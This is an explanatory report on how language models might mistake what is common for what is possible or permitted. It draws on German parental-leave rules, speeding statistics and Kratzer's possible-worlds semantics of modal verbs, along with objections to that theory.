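# How language models confuse what is common with what is possible or permitted

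## What is the difference between common, possible and permitted?

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large collections of text to predict the next word. People ask chat assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, about law, health, work and family life. Many of their questions contain a verb such as *can*, *may* or *should*, which can have several meanings. "Can a man take a year of parental leave?" may be a question about what the law allows, what a family can manage or, loosely, what fathers usually do. An assistant that answers one of these questions when the user meant another will mislead the user even if every fact in the reply is correct.

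The answers can differ for parental leave in Germany. Employed mothers and fathers have a right to unpaid leave of up to three years, and each parent has a separate entitlement for each child, according to Familienportal.NRW's *Parental leave*, a guide from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The parent must also meet certain requirements and notify the employer, according to *Taking parental leave* (2024) from BMFSFJ, the federal family ministry. A father who does so is legally permitted to take a year. Whether a particular father can manage a year is less certain. An interviewee in iwd, a German economics news service, calls the length of leave a question of money and says that not every family can or wants to use the full 36 months.

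What fathers usually do is different again. Familienportal.NRW's *Parental allowance* reports that in 2025 men in North Rhine-Westphalia planned to draw parental allowance for 4 months on average, and women for 15.1 months. A Bundestag paper gives 3.8 and 14.8 months for the whole country in 2024. The allowance is a state benefit, separate from the leave itself, so these figures are only a proxy for the length of leave. They are probably a good proxy for men, because according to IW (2026), the German Economic Institute's report on parental leave, men's leave mostly lasts well under a year and tends to coincide with the months of allowance. An assistant that replied "not really, most fathers take a few months" would therefore be about right on the statistics but would mislead a father who was asking about his rights.

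### Frequency, possibility and permission

Frequency, also called the base rate, is how often something happens in a population or a class of cases. The number depends on which class is chosen and how cases are counted. For *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, Zhang and Steinbach (2026) surveyed about 2,700 licensed drivers in the United States. In that survey, 48% said they had driven 15 miles per hour over a freeway limit at least once in the past 30 days, but only 4% said they did so regularly. Both figures are frequencies of speeding, so writers who call speeding "common" should say which one they mean.

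Something is possible if it could happen, whether or not it ever does. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish possibility from frequency with examples about cooling a drink. Chilling it with ice is probable, meaning both possible and common. Chilling it with snow is improbable, since it would work but few people do it. Chilling it with fire is impossible because it would break a law of nature. People often mean a narrower kind of possibility, which also depends on a person's money, health and obligations. Going a year without a salary breaks no law of nature, but a given family may be unable to afford it.

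Whether something is permitted depends on a body of rules or values, such as a statute, a hospital's regulations or a moral code. One body of rules can allow what another forbids, so the question "Is it permitted?" is incomplete until one knows which rules apply.

Everyday cases show that common, possible and permitted are different things. Speeding is common but forbidden. In free-flowing traffic in 2024, 43% of car drivers in Great Britain exceeded the limit on roads with a 30 mph limit and 44% did so on motorways, according to the official *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*. On single carriageways under the national speed limit, the share was 9%. The law forbids speeding on all of these roads, even though the share of drivers who speed is nearly five times as high on motorways as on these single carriageways. Conversely, the law in Britain and the United States allows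 a healthy adult to give a kidney to a stranger, but hardly anyone does.

Staying awake for five days is very rare but possible. Randy Gardner, a Californian schoolboy, stayed awake for about eleven days in the winter of 1963–64. An act can also be permitted but impossible, such as staying awake for five years, which no law forbids.

The only thing frequency proves about possibility or permission is that whatever happens is possible. Something that has never happened may still be possible, because perhaps nobody has tried it. Rarity does not prove that something is forbidden either, since people don't do most of the things they are allowed to do. Frequency can still be evidence. A visitor who sees no cars parked along a busy street may reasonably guess that the town forbids parking there, but should rely on the sign instead after reading it.

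### The vocabulary of modal verbs

Linguists call *can*, *may*, *might*, *must* and *should* modal auxiliaries. Each applies to an underlying clause, called the prejacent. In "Sandy might be home", an example from von Fintel's *Modality and Language* (2006), the prejacent is that Sandy is home, and the sentence presents this as a possibility. "Sandy must be home" has the same prejacent but presents it as a necessity. This difference between possibility and necessity is a difference in the modal's force. Force also comes in degrees. "Ought to" is weaker than "have to", so one can tell a friend that he ought to call his mother and add, without contradiction, that he does not have to.

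The second dimension is flavour, the kind of possibility or necessity that the speaker means. Von Fintel shows the range with *have to*, which is not strictly a modal auxiliary but has a similar meaning:

| Flavour | Possible or necessary given ... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | what is known | "It has to be raining" (people are coming in with wet umbrellas) |
| Deontic | laws, rules or moral principles | "Visitors have to leave by six pm" |
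| Bouletic | someone's wishes | "You have to go to bed in ten minutes" (a stern father) |
| Circumstantial | the circumstances | "I have to sneeze" |
| Teleological | a goal | "To get home in time, you have to take a taxi" |

Every flavour in the table except the epistemic one counts as a root sense, a label von Fintel finds opaque. Ability is also a root sense, because "Ann can swim" is about what Ann is able to do, regardless of what anyone knows about it.

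Speakers can thus use the same verb to make quite different claims, and listeners rely on context to tell which is meant. In the standard theory, context supplies a modal base (the facts held fixed) and an ordering source (the standard applied to them). The choice of verb also narrows the meaning. *Might* is mostly epistemic. *May* can be epistemic or express permission. With negation, "He may not have any cake" refuses permission, while "He may not be home" means that he might be out. Plain *can* is not easily read as epistemic. As von Fintel points out, "Sandy can be home" is an odd way of guessing where Sandy is, though "Sandy cannot be home" is natural.

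In the parental-leave question, the prejacent is that a man takes a year of parental leave, and the force is possibility. On a deontic reading, the answer in Germany is yes. On a circumstantial reading, it depends on the family. "Fathers usually take a few months" fits neither reading, because it states how often something like the prejacent is true. A base-rate reading treats a modal question as a question about how often the thing happens. This is not always a mistake, since some modal questions do concern likelihood, and a user may well want to know what other fathers do. But *can* resists the epistemic sense, so it is not the verb that most naturally suggests a base-rate reading.

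### What people do and what they approve of

"Normal" behaviour can mean what people do or what they think one should do. Psychologists call the first a descriptive norm and the second an injunctive norm. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), a study of language models, distinguishes them with two questions about a person who witnesses a crime and knows the offender. "Do people report it in that situation?" is about the descriptive norm, and "Is it right to report it in that situation?" is about the injunctive norm.

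That second question is slightly too strong, because answering it means judging the act itself. An injunctive norm is a fact about what a group approves of, which a survey can measure by asking its members. Someone can know that her neighbours approve of keeping quiet and still think they are wrong.

Both kinds of norm can be reported as percentages, which makes them easy to confuse. In the American survey, 48% of drivers had recently gone 15 mph over a freeway limit, and 83% believed that people important to them would disapprove of doing so. The 48% measures behaviour, while the 83% strictly measures a perceived injunctive norm, because it concerns beliefs about other people's disapproval. Zhang and Steinbach also asked about the behaviour of others, and 91% said that drivers in their neighbourhood went too fast on freeways at least sometimes. Someone who saw only the 91% could easily conclude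 that nobody disapproves of speeding.

People can approve of driving that the law forbids. *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) reports that many participants in its eight focus groups, which included 58 drivers, considered driving about 10 mph over the posted limit acceptable and unlikely to bring a fine. In the accompanying survey of more than 16,000 drivers, 49% agreed that driving with the flow of traffic was safer for them than obeying the limit. Neither belief changes the legal limit. Many drivers go 15 mph over even though both the law and perceived opinion are against it, but at 10 mph over, at least in those focus groups, opinion sided with the drivers.

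Approval also does not determine what is morally permissible. Most free people in many past societies accepted slavery, but that did not make it right. An accurate report of an injunctive norm describes what a group approves or disapproves of. It may help somebody decide what to do, but it does not establish whether an act is moral, just as a count of speeding cars does not establish whether speeding is legal.

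### What a language model computes

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next (strictly, to each token, a word or a piece of a word). Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the string probability, the probability of that exact sequence of words:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Because the products quickly become tiny, researchers usually add logarithms instead, as Lepori and colleagues do. A string's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. In base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, and each additional bit halves the string's probability.

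Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is given the text "She chilled the drink using" and assigns *ice* a probability of 1/2 and *snow* a probability of 1/64. The surprisal of *ice* is then 1 bit and that of *snow* is 6 bits, which matches the fact that people chill drinks with ice far more often. Now suppose the model also assigns *frozen* a probability of 1/32 and, after *frozen*, assigns *water* a probability of 1/4. The string "frozen water" then has a probability of 1/32 × 1/4 = 1/128, or a surprisal of 7 bits. This makes it less probable than "snow", even though it describes the same event as "ice", which is the usual way to chill a drink.

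String probability differs from event probability partly because of wording and partly because people do not write about events in proportion to how often they occur. They seldom mention the obvious and often write about the unusual, a tendency known as reporting bias. Newspapers report a plane crash but not the thousands of planes that landed safely that day. English speakers have much more reason to write "black sheep" than "white sheep", so a reader who knew sheep only from these phrases would be wrong about their usual colour. Lepori and colleagues cite 2013 work by Gordon and Van Durme to show that internet text overrepresents unlikely events, and add that it contains countless pages about invented worlds. A model that reproduced the statistics of its training text would therefore have unreliable base rates, and would often overestimate how common rare things are.

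If a model gives *yes* a probability of 0.7 after the parental-leave question, 0.7 is the model's probability that *yes* is the next word. It is not the share of fathers who take a year of leave, or a measure of how far German law permits them to. Many things affect this probability, including how the user phrased the question and what kind of document the text so far resembles.

The kind of text a prompt resembles matters most in a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Given the parental-leave question, a base model may continue with a second question, as a list of frequently asked questions would, or with an anecdote, as a parents' forum might. Developers turn such a model into an assistant by training it further, typically on examples of good replies and on ratings of the replies it produces. The assistant still generates its answer word by word, but the probabilities now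 also reflect what the developers and raters rewarded, such as accuracy, helpfulness or caution. Many assistants also write out intermediate reasoning or search the web before they reply. The most probable continuation in the original training text may therefore be a poor guide to what an assistant will answer.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that language models sometimes answer questions about what is possible or permitted as if they were about what is common. When a user asks whether someone can or may do something, the model leans towards *no* if the thing is rare and *yes* if it is common, and gives too little weight to the relevant rules or circumstances. It could treat rare things as impossible or forbidden, or common things as acceptable. A model could make one of these errors without the others. For example, it might be quite good at recognising that a strange event could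 happen, but still infer what people should do from what most people do.

Models might be expected to make such errors because they learn from text in which people constantly mix remarks about what is usual with remarks about what is allowed. But there is also reason to doubt this, since the same text includes statutes and official guides that state the rules outright, and assistant training can reward a model for using them.

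A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model has confused rarity with prohibition. A model that says a German father can't take a year of leave may have made this mistake, but it may also have applied another country's law or lacked information about Germany's. Better evidence would come from cases in which the rule stays fixed while the frequency changes. British drivers, for example, speed 44% of the time on motorways and 9% of the time on some rural roads. A model would be showing the confusion if it were more lenient about the legality of speeding on motorways because speeding is more common there, but not if it mentioned the percentages and gave the same legal answer for both roads.

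The influence could also run in the opposite direction. A model's firm judgments about what people should do might distort its estimates of what they actually do. For example, it might tell a user that few drivers speed, on the grounds that speeding is wrong. This would also confuse what is common with what is permitted, but the confusion would distort the model's estimate of the base rate rather than result from the base rate.

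## How does context settle what a modal verb means?

We can show that an assistant answered the wrong question only if we know what the question meant. Most linguists start from the theory of modal verbs that Angelika Kratzer, a linguist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, developed in papers from 1977, 1981 and 1991 and revised in 2012. On her account, *can* has a single, fairly minimal meaning, and context supplies the rest. A base-rate reading, which treats a question about what is possible or permitted as one about what is common, therefore relies on the wrong context.

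### One meaning per verb

"John may watch TV" can report a permission or a guess about John's habits. Kratzer argued that both readings use the same *may* and that context settles which is meant. Hacquard (2011), in *Modality*, lays out the reasons. If each sense needed a separate verb spelled *may*, permission alone would require many, since the rule might come from John's father, his mother, a dormitory or a prison. Speakers can also state the sense, as in "In view of his father's orders, John may watch TV". The added phrase is not redundant, so the *may* in that sentence must be neutral. The same neutral *may* works in the other sentences if context supplies the phrase when the speaker omits it. French *pouvoir* and Italian *potere* have a similar range of senses, and it would be strange if language after language had the same accidental homonyms.

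Kratzer calls the missing material a conversational background, which is a set of propositions, such as the things a detective knows or the provisions of a law. *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean* (Kratzer, 1977) defines *must* through logical consequence and *can* through compatibility. Linguists usually put this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. "Must p" is true if p holds in every world where all the background propositions are true. "Can p" is true if p holds in at least one of those worlds. When detectives conclude that Mary must be the culprit, the background includes the facts that she has a motive and no alibi and that nobody else has a motive.

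The background can differ from world to world. In a world where German law capped parental leave at six months, "what the law requires" would refer to different propositions, and a question about what the law allows would have a different answer.

### Broken and conflicting rules

This simple version fails when somebody has broken a rule. In an example from von Fintel, a city bans double parking without exception and fines anyone who does it. Robin has double-parked, so "Robin must pay a fine" seems true. But in worlds where everyone obeys the bylaws, nobody double-parks and nobody pays a fine for it, so the simple version wrongly makes the sentence false.

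Conflicting rules cause worse trouble. Kratzer imagined a legal system made up of judges' rulings. Nobody disputes the ruling that murder is a crime. One judge has ruled that goat owners are liable for the damage their goats do, and another has ruled that they are not. No world fits all three rulings. "Must p" is false only if p is false in some world that fits the rulings, so every sentence with *must* comes out true, including "Murder must not be a crime". "May p" is true only if p is true in some world that fits the rulings, so every sentence with *may* comes out false.

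Kratzer's papers of 1981 and 1991 solved this by separating facts, which form the modal base, from ideals, which form the ordering source. Robin's double parking is a fact, so Robin breaks the ban in every world under consideration. The worlds in which Robin pays a fine still come closer to the bylaws than the others. "Robin must pay a fine" is true because it concerns only the worlds that come closest.

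### How the ranking works

Write w for the actual world, f(w) for the propositions in the modal base and g(w) for those in the ordering source. The accessible worlds are the ones where every proposition in f(w) is true. Among these, a world v is at least as good as a world u if v satisfies every proposition of the ordering source that u satisfies:

{p ∈ g(w) : p is true in u} ⊆ {p ∈ g(w) : p is true in v}

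If v is at least as good as u but u is not at least as good as v, then v is strictly better. The best worlds are the accessible worlds that have no strictly better rival. The truth conditions are then short:

- "Must p" is true in w if p is true in all the best worlds.
- "Can p" and "may p" are true in w if p is true in at least one of the best worlds.

The ranking compares worlds by which rules they satisfy, not by how many. In the goat case, a world where murder is a crime and owners are liable satisfies two rulings, and so does a world where murder is a crime and owners are not liable. Neither set of satisfied rulings contains the other, so the two worlds are unordered and both are among the best. "Goat owners may be liable" and "Goat owners may not be liable" are therefore both true. The ranking also gives the right result for murder, which is a crime in all the best worlds.

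These truth conditions presuppose that there are best worlds, which is called the limit assumption. The assumption can fail. Suppose a debtor owes something in every accessible world, and the ordering source contains the propositions that the debt is below one euro, below half a euro, below a quarter and so on without end. Then for every accessible world there is a better one. Kratzer's original definition covers such cases. It makes "Must p" true if for every accessible world u there is an accessible world v, at least as good as u, such that p holds in every accessible world at least as good as v. "The debt must be under a cent" is then true. *Priority modality* (Kaufmann 2026), a survey of modals that concern rules, goals and wishes, uses the simpler version with best worlds, which is enough for the parental-leave question.

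Kratzer distinguished two kinds of modal base. An epistemic base holds what someone knows, and a circumstantial base holds relevant facts about the world. In her example, a speaker knows that no hydrangeas grow in a region. "Hydrangeas might be growing here" is false because it conflicts with what the speaker knows. "Hydrangeas can grow here" may still be true, even though the base rate of hydrangeas in the region is zero, because it depends on the soil and the climate.

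Kratzer has since revised parts of the theory. In *The Notional Category of Modality* (2012), she asks readers to rely on that version instead of the 1981 and 1991 texts. Her 2012 book also includes the 1977 paper, with changes she describes as only stylistic. According to Kaufmann, the 2012 version drops the division between epistemic and circumstantial bases, and instead starts from a particular situation in the actual world and considers the worlds that contain a counterpart of it. Kaufmann adds that nobody has yet turned this into a theory that fully predicts which worlds count. The older division is still more convenient for most purposes, including this report.

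### Parental leave in four worlds

Suppose an employed father in Germany has a newborn child. He takes either a year of leave or two weeks, and he either gives his employer written notice or doesn't. If nothing else is open, the modal base leaves four worlds. The table shows which are best under three ordering sources. The third, that leave is under a month, stands in for the normal course of events. This norm is invented; in fact, German fathers plan to draw nearly four months of parental allowance on average.

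| World | Leave | Notice | Empty ordering source | "He gives notice" | "Leave is under a month" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a year | yes | best | best | |
| 2 | a year | no | best | | |
| 3 | two weeks | yes | best | best | best |
| 4 | two weeks | no | best | | best |
| "He can take a year" | | | true | true | false |

With an empty ordering source, all four worlds tie, and he takes a year in two of them, so "he can take a year" is true. The sentence is also true with the legal ordering source, because worlds 1 and 3 are best and he takes a year in world 1. With the stereotypical ordering source, only the worlds where he takes two weeks remain, so the sentence is false. The facts and the verb are the same in all three cases, so a base-rate reading can be modelled as using the wrong ordering source.

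The stereotypical ordering source also gives other wrong answers. "He has to give notice" is true under the legal ordering source, because he gives notice in both of the best worlds, but false under the stereotypical one, because the best worlds include world 4, where he does not give notice. A father who relied on the stereotypical answers would believe that he had no right to a year and no duty to tell his employer. He might also hear that he *has to* take less than a month, because he does so in all the best worlds in the stereotypical column.

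Someone could list every requirement of German law correctly and still give the wrong answer by treating the custom as one more requirement. Suppose the ordering source contains both the legal requirement that he give notice and the custom that leave is under a month. World 3 satisfies both and is the only best world, so "he can take a year" is again false.

In this example, the law's entry in the ordering source is that the father gives notice, not that he *must* give notice, because a definition of *must* that relied on propositions containing *must* would be circular. Actual statutes are full of modal words, so the linguist Fabrice Nauze objected that they cannot serve as ordering sources. Kaufmann answers that the ordering source is a description of what happens in a world where everyone complies, which has to be worked out from the text of the law and is distinct from it. That description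 does not include the father's right to a year. He may take a year because nothing in the ordering source rules it out. This account explains the permission but misses part of the legal entitlement, which also binds the employer.

A wrong "no" can also have other causes in this model. If the family's savings would run out after three months, that fact belongs in the modal base for a question about feasibility. It rules out Worlds 1 and 2, so "no" is the right answer to that question. If an assistant applies Danish law to a German father, it has used the right kind of ordering source with the wrong contents. The answer is a base-rate reading only when custom replaces the law or is added to it.

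Stereotypical ordering sources have a proper use in explaining claims drawn from evidence. Someone who sees wet umbrellas may say "It must be raining", which is weaker than "It is raining", although *must* expresses necessity. According to Kratzer, the speaker considers only the most normal worlds compatible with the evidence. The actual world may be an abnormal one, in which people have walked under a sprinkler. In her papers, Kratzer pairs stereotypical ordering sources with epistemic modal bases, and she pairs circumstantial bases with laws, aims and wishes or with no ordering source. Since *can* resists the epistemic sense, a base-rate reading of "he can take a year" gives the verb an epistemic base and a stereotypical ordering source, a combination that English hardly allows for *can*.

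Kratzer's model is also cruder than a statistic. An ordering source contains propositions, so someone has to decide that leave under a month is normal and longer leave is not. After that, the model gives the same result for a country where 5% of fathers take a year and one where 0.01% do. Kratzer did use the ranking to define grades such as "a slight possibility", but whether that suits words for probability is disputed.

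### When a fact turns into an obligation

A well-known objection to Kratzer's theory concerns the step from what people do to what they must do. *Is a Possible-Worlds Semantics of Modality Possible?* (Zvolenszky 2002) considers the singer Britney Spears, whose contract with Pepsi forbids her to drink any other cola in public. In the theory, an *if*-clause adds its content to the modal base. This works well for "If Britney Spears drinks cola in public, then she must drink Pepsi". The *if*-clause leaves only worlds where she drinks cola, and in the ones that best fit the contract, the cola is Pepsi.

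The theory makes "If she drinks Coke in public, then she must drink Coke in public" true, even though her contract forbids her to do so. The *if*-clause leaves only worlds where she drinks Coke in public. All of them break the contract, but some are better than others, and she drinks Coke in those because she drinks it in all the worlds that are left. The same reasoning makes "If teenagers drink then teenagers may drink" true under American law. It also applies to anything that follows from the *if*-clause. If she drinks Pepsi at 4 a.m., according to the theory her contract requires her to be awake at that hour.

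The four worlds give the same result. If we remove the worlds with a year of leave, "he must take two weeks" is true under any ordering source. Anyone who treats what fathers usually do as a settled fact about this father will conclude that he is obliged to do the same. The example avoids this problem only because its modal base leaves the length of the leave open.

One repair is to require that the modal base always leave the prejacent open. *The If P, Ought P Problem* (Carr 2014) gives several reasons why this is not enough. If the requirement were built into *ought*, a sentence such as "If you beat up elderly people, you ought to beat up elderly people" would be defective, neither true nor false, but people find it plainly false. Some sentences of this form are also true and informative, such as "If Ryan is taking a break, he has to take one", said of a workaholic. Zvolenszky had raised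 a similar point against an earlier proposal by the linguist Annette Frank, which removes the fact in question from the modal base before *must* is evaluated. Frank's proposal makes the Coke sentence false, but it also makes "If the Dalai Lama is angry, then he should be angry" false, and many would accept that sentence about a man who never gets angry without good reason.

A more popular reply, which Kratzer adopted in 2012, is that these sentences contain two modals. The *if*-clause restricts a silent epistemic *must*, and the spoken *must* has its own modal base. The Coke sentence then means roughly that in the most normal worlds where Britney Spears drinks Coke in public, her contract obliges her to. It doesn't, so the sentence is false. Chung (2020), in *Intervention in deontic reasoning*, argues that this reply can also account for the Dalai Lama sentence. If he is angry, the most likely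 explanation is that something has provoked him, and given the provocation he should be angry. People don't similarly infer from Spears drinking Coke that she had a good reason to.

The next question is which facts the second modal base should hold fixed. Carr's counterexample is the library rule "If you return books late, you have to pay a fine." If the second modal base leaves the lateness open, the best worlds are those where the books come back on time and nobody pays, so the sentence is false. The lateness must therefore stay fixed, even though the Coke-drinking must vary. Chung finds the same difficulty in the Dalai Lama example, where the provocation must stay fixed and the anger must vary. He borrows a solution from the study of causation. To judge whether someone ought to do something, we compare worlds where they do it with worlds where they don't, changing the act but leaving its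 causes as they were.

Chung's proposal seems to draw the distinction in the right place, but linguists and philosophers have not agreed on a solution. In a 2015 guest lecture, Zvolenszky still called the use of two modals ad hoc and too narrow. She had concluded in 2002 that facts about laws and desires cannot be derived from what happens in any set of worlds and must be stated separately. Kendrick (2024) proposes a solution using default logic, a formal treatment of rules that have exceptions. Finlay, in *'Ought'*, thinks the ordering source was a mistake for normative modals. None of this affects the verdicts in the table, where there is no *if*-clause and both lengths of leave are open, but it does show that the choice of facts to hold fixed can decide a question about duties before anyone has looked at the rules.

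### Ability and luck

The other objection concerns *can* when it expresses ability. In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) describe a game of darts in which Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the board, says "I can hit the bullseye on this throw". Her claim is true on Kratzer's account, because hitting the bullseye is compatible with her physical make-up and circumstances, so there is an accessible world where she hits it. Most people would not agree that it is true, though they might grant that it *can happen* that she hits the bullseye, which is a different claim.

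Adding a stereotypical ordering source, which leaves out abnormal worlds, does not fix the plain existential analysis, as Mandelkern and colleagues show. It would rule out the worlds where Susie hits a bullseye, because she would not normally hit one. But it would also rule out the worlds where she says "The world is everything that is the case", the opening of a famous work of philosophy. A small child would hardly ever say that sentence, yet Susie can, because she speaks English. An action's low base rate is therefore no guide to whether someone can do it, even where the plain existential analysis is too generous.

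The two cases differ in what would happen if Susie tried. If she tried to say the sentence, she would succeed, but if she tried to hit the bullseye, it is not clear that she would. An analysis that goes back to Hume captures this difference by equating "she can" with "she would if she tried". It also explains why people hesitate to say that Susie *can't* hit the bullseye, since they are unsure what would happen if she tried. But it fails for sentences that express compulsion, such as "I cannot but eat another cookie". Mandelkern and colleagues propose instead that someone can do a thing if trying some action practically available to them would result in their doing it. Whether an action is available depends partly on whether the person knows that it is a way of doing the thing. A person who does not know the combination of a safe cannot open it in this sense, even though she could turn the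 dial to the right numbers.

Santorio's *Ability as Dependence Modality* defends the existential analysis but adds a presupposition. On this view, "Ava is able to hit the target" requires an accessible world where she hits it, and presupposes that whether she hits it depends on her. In one example, a mediocre player, Ben, throws a dart that a magician is about to steer to the target with a spell. Ben cannot miss, but it sounds wrong to say that he is able to hit the target, because nothing about him affects the outcome. The presupposition still holds when the sentence is negated, which explains why both "Ava is able to hit the target" and "Ava is not able to hit the target" sound wrong when she is a beginner who might get lucky.

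Santorio also denies that ability has anything essential to do with action. People say that a theory is able to explain the data, even though a theory does not try to do anything. This is a problem for an analysis of ability in terms of trying, at least as an account of the word *able*, although the example of Susie's dart is compatible with both views.

The dispute matters for the feasibility sense of the parental-leave question. Suppose a father could afford a year without pay only if he won the lottery. If the modal base doesn't fix the result of the draw, it includes a world where he wins and takes the year, so the plain existential analysis makes "he can take a year" true, but his family would say he can't. A good answer about feasibility has to consider what the father could bring about with his own savings, job and household, which can't be determined by counting other fathers.

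### How hearers find the intended sense

In Kratzer's theory, context supplies the modal base and the ordering source. The theory does not explain how hearers recover them, but grammar and the situation provide many clues.

The choice of verb can settle which meaning is intended. According to Kaufmann, German *darf*, the present indicative of *dürfen*, expresses only permission unless the sentence is negative. "Darf ein Mann ein Jahr Elternzeit nehmen?" can therefore only be asking whether it is allowed, while the English "Can a man take a year of parental leave?" could also be asking whether it is possible. The subjunctive *dürfte* is ambiguous too, since "Hans dürfte daheim bleiben" can mean either that Hans would be allowed to stay at home or that he will probably do so.

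Tense and aspect narrow the choice further. Hacquard points out that "John had to be home" can mean that John was under an obligation in the past (the root reading) or that the speaker now infers he was at home then (the epistemic reading). A perfect infinitive usually makes the reading epistemic, so "He may have taken a year" rarely expresses permission, whereas "He may take a year" often does. In French, aspect even affects whether the sentence implies that the event happened. The perfective "Jane a pu prendre le train" implies that Jane took the train, while the imperfective "Jane pouvait prendre le train" is compatible with her having flown instead.

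When two modals occur together, their order helps settle what each one means. "John may have to watch TV" means that, for all the speaker knows, John is under an obligation to watch TV. It cannot mean that John has permission to be certain to watch TV. Hacquard links such facts to a modal's position in the structure of the sentence. A high modal relates to the act of speaking, and so to what the speaker knows or to a permission the speaker is giving. A low modal relates to the event the verb describes, and so to the circumstances of the people involved.

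The subject is a weaker cue. Root senses often concern what the subject is free or obliged to do. When "The governor may shake hands with the prisoner" gives permission, it does not entail that the prisoner may shake hands with the governor. When both sentences are guesses, they entail each other. But a car park sign that reads "There may be up to five cars in the lot at one time" states a rule, even though *there* refers to nobody. The subject can also determine whose rules count. "Exactly two children have to win" can be true of a race with one winner, if two sets of parents have each demanded that their child win. "Can a man take a year?" leaves open which man, employer, contract and household are meant, so a reader is likely to look for a general rule. "Can my husband take a year?" makes the couple's circumstances more relevant.

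A modal verb's meaning also depends on who is speaking. An employer who tells a father "You may take a year" can be granting permission by saying so, while a colleague who says the same thing is reporting a rule or perhaps guessing. In a question, the meaning depends on the authority of the person addressed. "Can I take a year?" is normally a request when put to a manager and an inquiry about rights when put to a lawyer. An assistant has no authority over anyone's leave, so a user who asks it this question is unlikely to be asking for its permission.

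The preceding conversation often outweighs all of these. If a passenger asks a conductor whether there is time to buy food before the train leaves, "You can go and buy something" means that the passenger can do so and still catch the train, although nobody has named catching the train as the standard. A user who has just written that her family has €8,000 in savings probably wants to know whether they can afford a year. One who has mentioned a dispute with an employer is asking about the law. A journalist who has asked how German fathers divide their leave may be using *can* loosely, and for her the average is a sensible answer. When the question arrives alone, the verb still makes it unlikely that the user wants a guess about likelihood, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly between law and feasibility. An assistant can answer both questions in a sentence each.

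## When does a modal question really ask what is likely?

Some modal questions are about what is normal or likely, and a base rate is a good answer to them. A traveller who asks "Is the 8:15 likely to be late?" wants to know how often it is late. These questions can be hard to distinguish from questions about rules and circumstances, because English uses some of the same verbs for both.

### *Probably*, *might*, *should* and *can*

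*Probably* and *likely* are the clearest cases. If the 8:15 was late on 70 of the last 100 weekdays, an assistant can say, mainly because of that record, that it will probably be late tomorrow. Theorists disagree about how likely something must be to count as probable. *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals* (Holliday and Icard, 2013) defines "probably" as "more likely than not", a threshold of one half. *Talking about probability* (2015) describes a threshold that varies with context, partly because people's judgments depend on how many other outcomes they have in mind. A horse with a 40% chance may seem a likely winner in a field of ten but not in a race against one rival.

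*Might* requires much less. On the usual account, "The train might be late" is true if nothing the speaker knows rules it out. If the train is late one day in 25, the answer to "Might it be late?" is still yes. "No, it runs on time 96% of the time" is wrong, even though the statistic is correct. The linguist Daniel Lassiter holds that the probability must exceed some threshold, which would explain why nobody warns passengers that a meteorite might hit the train. But any sensible threshold for *might* would be far below one half.

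People can say "The train should be here by now" while staring at an empty track, even though the sentence looks like a statement of probability. In *So-called epistemic should*, the linguist Copley (2004) concludes that this *should* describes what happens if things take their normal course, and leaves open whether they have done so, rather than measuring the speaker's confidence. Copley's evidence is that "Max must be there, but I have absolutely no idea whether he is" sounds contradictory, while the same sentence with *should* in place of *must* is fine.

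A speaker can say that something should be the case while knowing that it isn't. According to the philosopher Eric Swanson, in *Constraint Semantics and the Language of Subjective Uncertainty*, "They should be here by now, but they're not" is natural, while the same sentence with *might* is odd. *Should* is supposed to express a kind of necessity and *might* only a possibility, yet saying *might* commits the speaker to more. Swanson explains this by saying that *must* and *might* relate the claim they modify to a set of premises and also convey something about how probable the speaker thinks it is, while *should* only relates the claim to premises. A base rate can therefore support "The train should be here by now" by showing when the train normally arrives. If a signal has failed down the line, the sentence can still be true even though the train is almost certainly not here.

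*Can* is also used to express frequency in general statements, such as "Winters here can be harsh". This roughly means that some winters here are harsh, not that harsh winters are permitted or that the next one is likely to be harsh. If someone asks "Can winters here be harsh?", a good answer is "Yes, about one in five". This use requires a subject that covers many cases, such as winters, or one that varies over time, as in "Anna can be rude".

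Plain *can* does not usually express how likely a single event is. People forecast rain with "It might rain tomorrow" or "It could rain tomorrow", not "It can rain tomorrow". The main exceptions are negative sentences and incredulous questions, such as "Can he have left already?" In most other sentences, *can* concerns abilities, permissions or circumstances, and someone who is able or allowed to do something may still be unlikely to do it. Adding *probably* does not change this, so "He can probably take a year" means that he probably has the right or the means to do so, not that he probably will.

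The subject of "Can a man take a year of parental leave?" does cover many cases, so someone could read the question like the one about winters, as "Do some men take a year?" The answer is yes even if only a few men do, so "No, most fathers take a few months" is wrong on this reading too. The statistics would support a "no" only if *can* meant "usually" or "probably", which it means only in very loose speech, if at all.

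### "How much should a nurse earn?"

*Should* is the hardest case because both kinds of reading are natural. A nurse with a job offer who asks "How much should a nurse earn?" probably wants to know the going rate. A voter who asks the same question during a strike wants to know what would be fair. A payroll clerk may want to know what the agreed pay scale requires. Suppose nurses in some region earn £38,000 on average, the pay scale entitles them to £39,500, and the voter, after hearing all the arguments, would settle on £45,000. Each figure is a correct answer to one person's question. If an assistant replies only "About £38,000", the voter may mistake the average for a judgment about fairness.

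Grammar is little help in telling whether a modal question asks what is likely. A perfect infinitive usually gives *may* an epistemic sense, but "The letter should have arrived yesterday" can mean either that the speaker expected it yesterday or that someone had a duty to deliver it by then. The verb's strength doesn't distinguish the two senses either, because *should* is weaker than *must* for both duties and predictions.

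The readings are also hard to separate. Suppose a train is scheduled for nine o'clock but usually comes at ten past, and it is now five past. Should the train be here by now? It should according to the timetable, but not going by when it usually arrives. Copley paraphrases the sentence about Max as saying that he is there if things go as they are supposed to, and "supposed to" has the same double meaning. People also avoid using *should* to express an expectation of something unwelcome. A commuter whose train breaks down most mornings expects it to break down today, but would hardly say "It should break down today". So a speaker who uses *should* to express an expectation often expresses some approval too.

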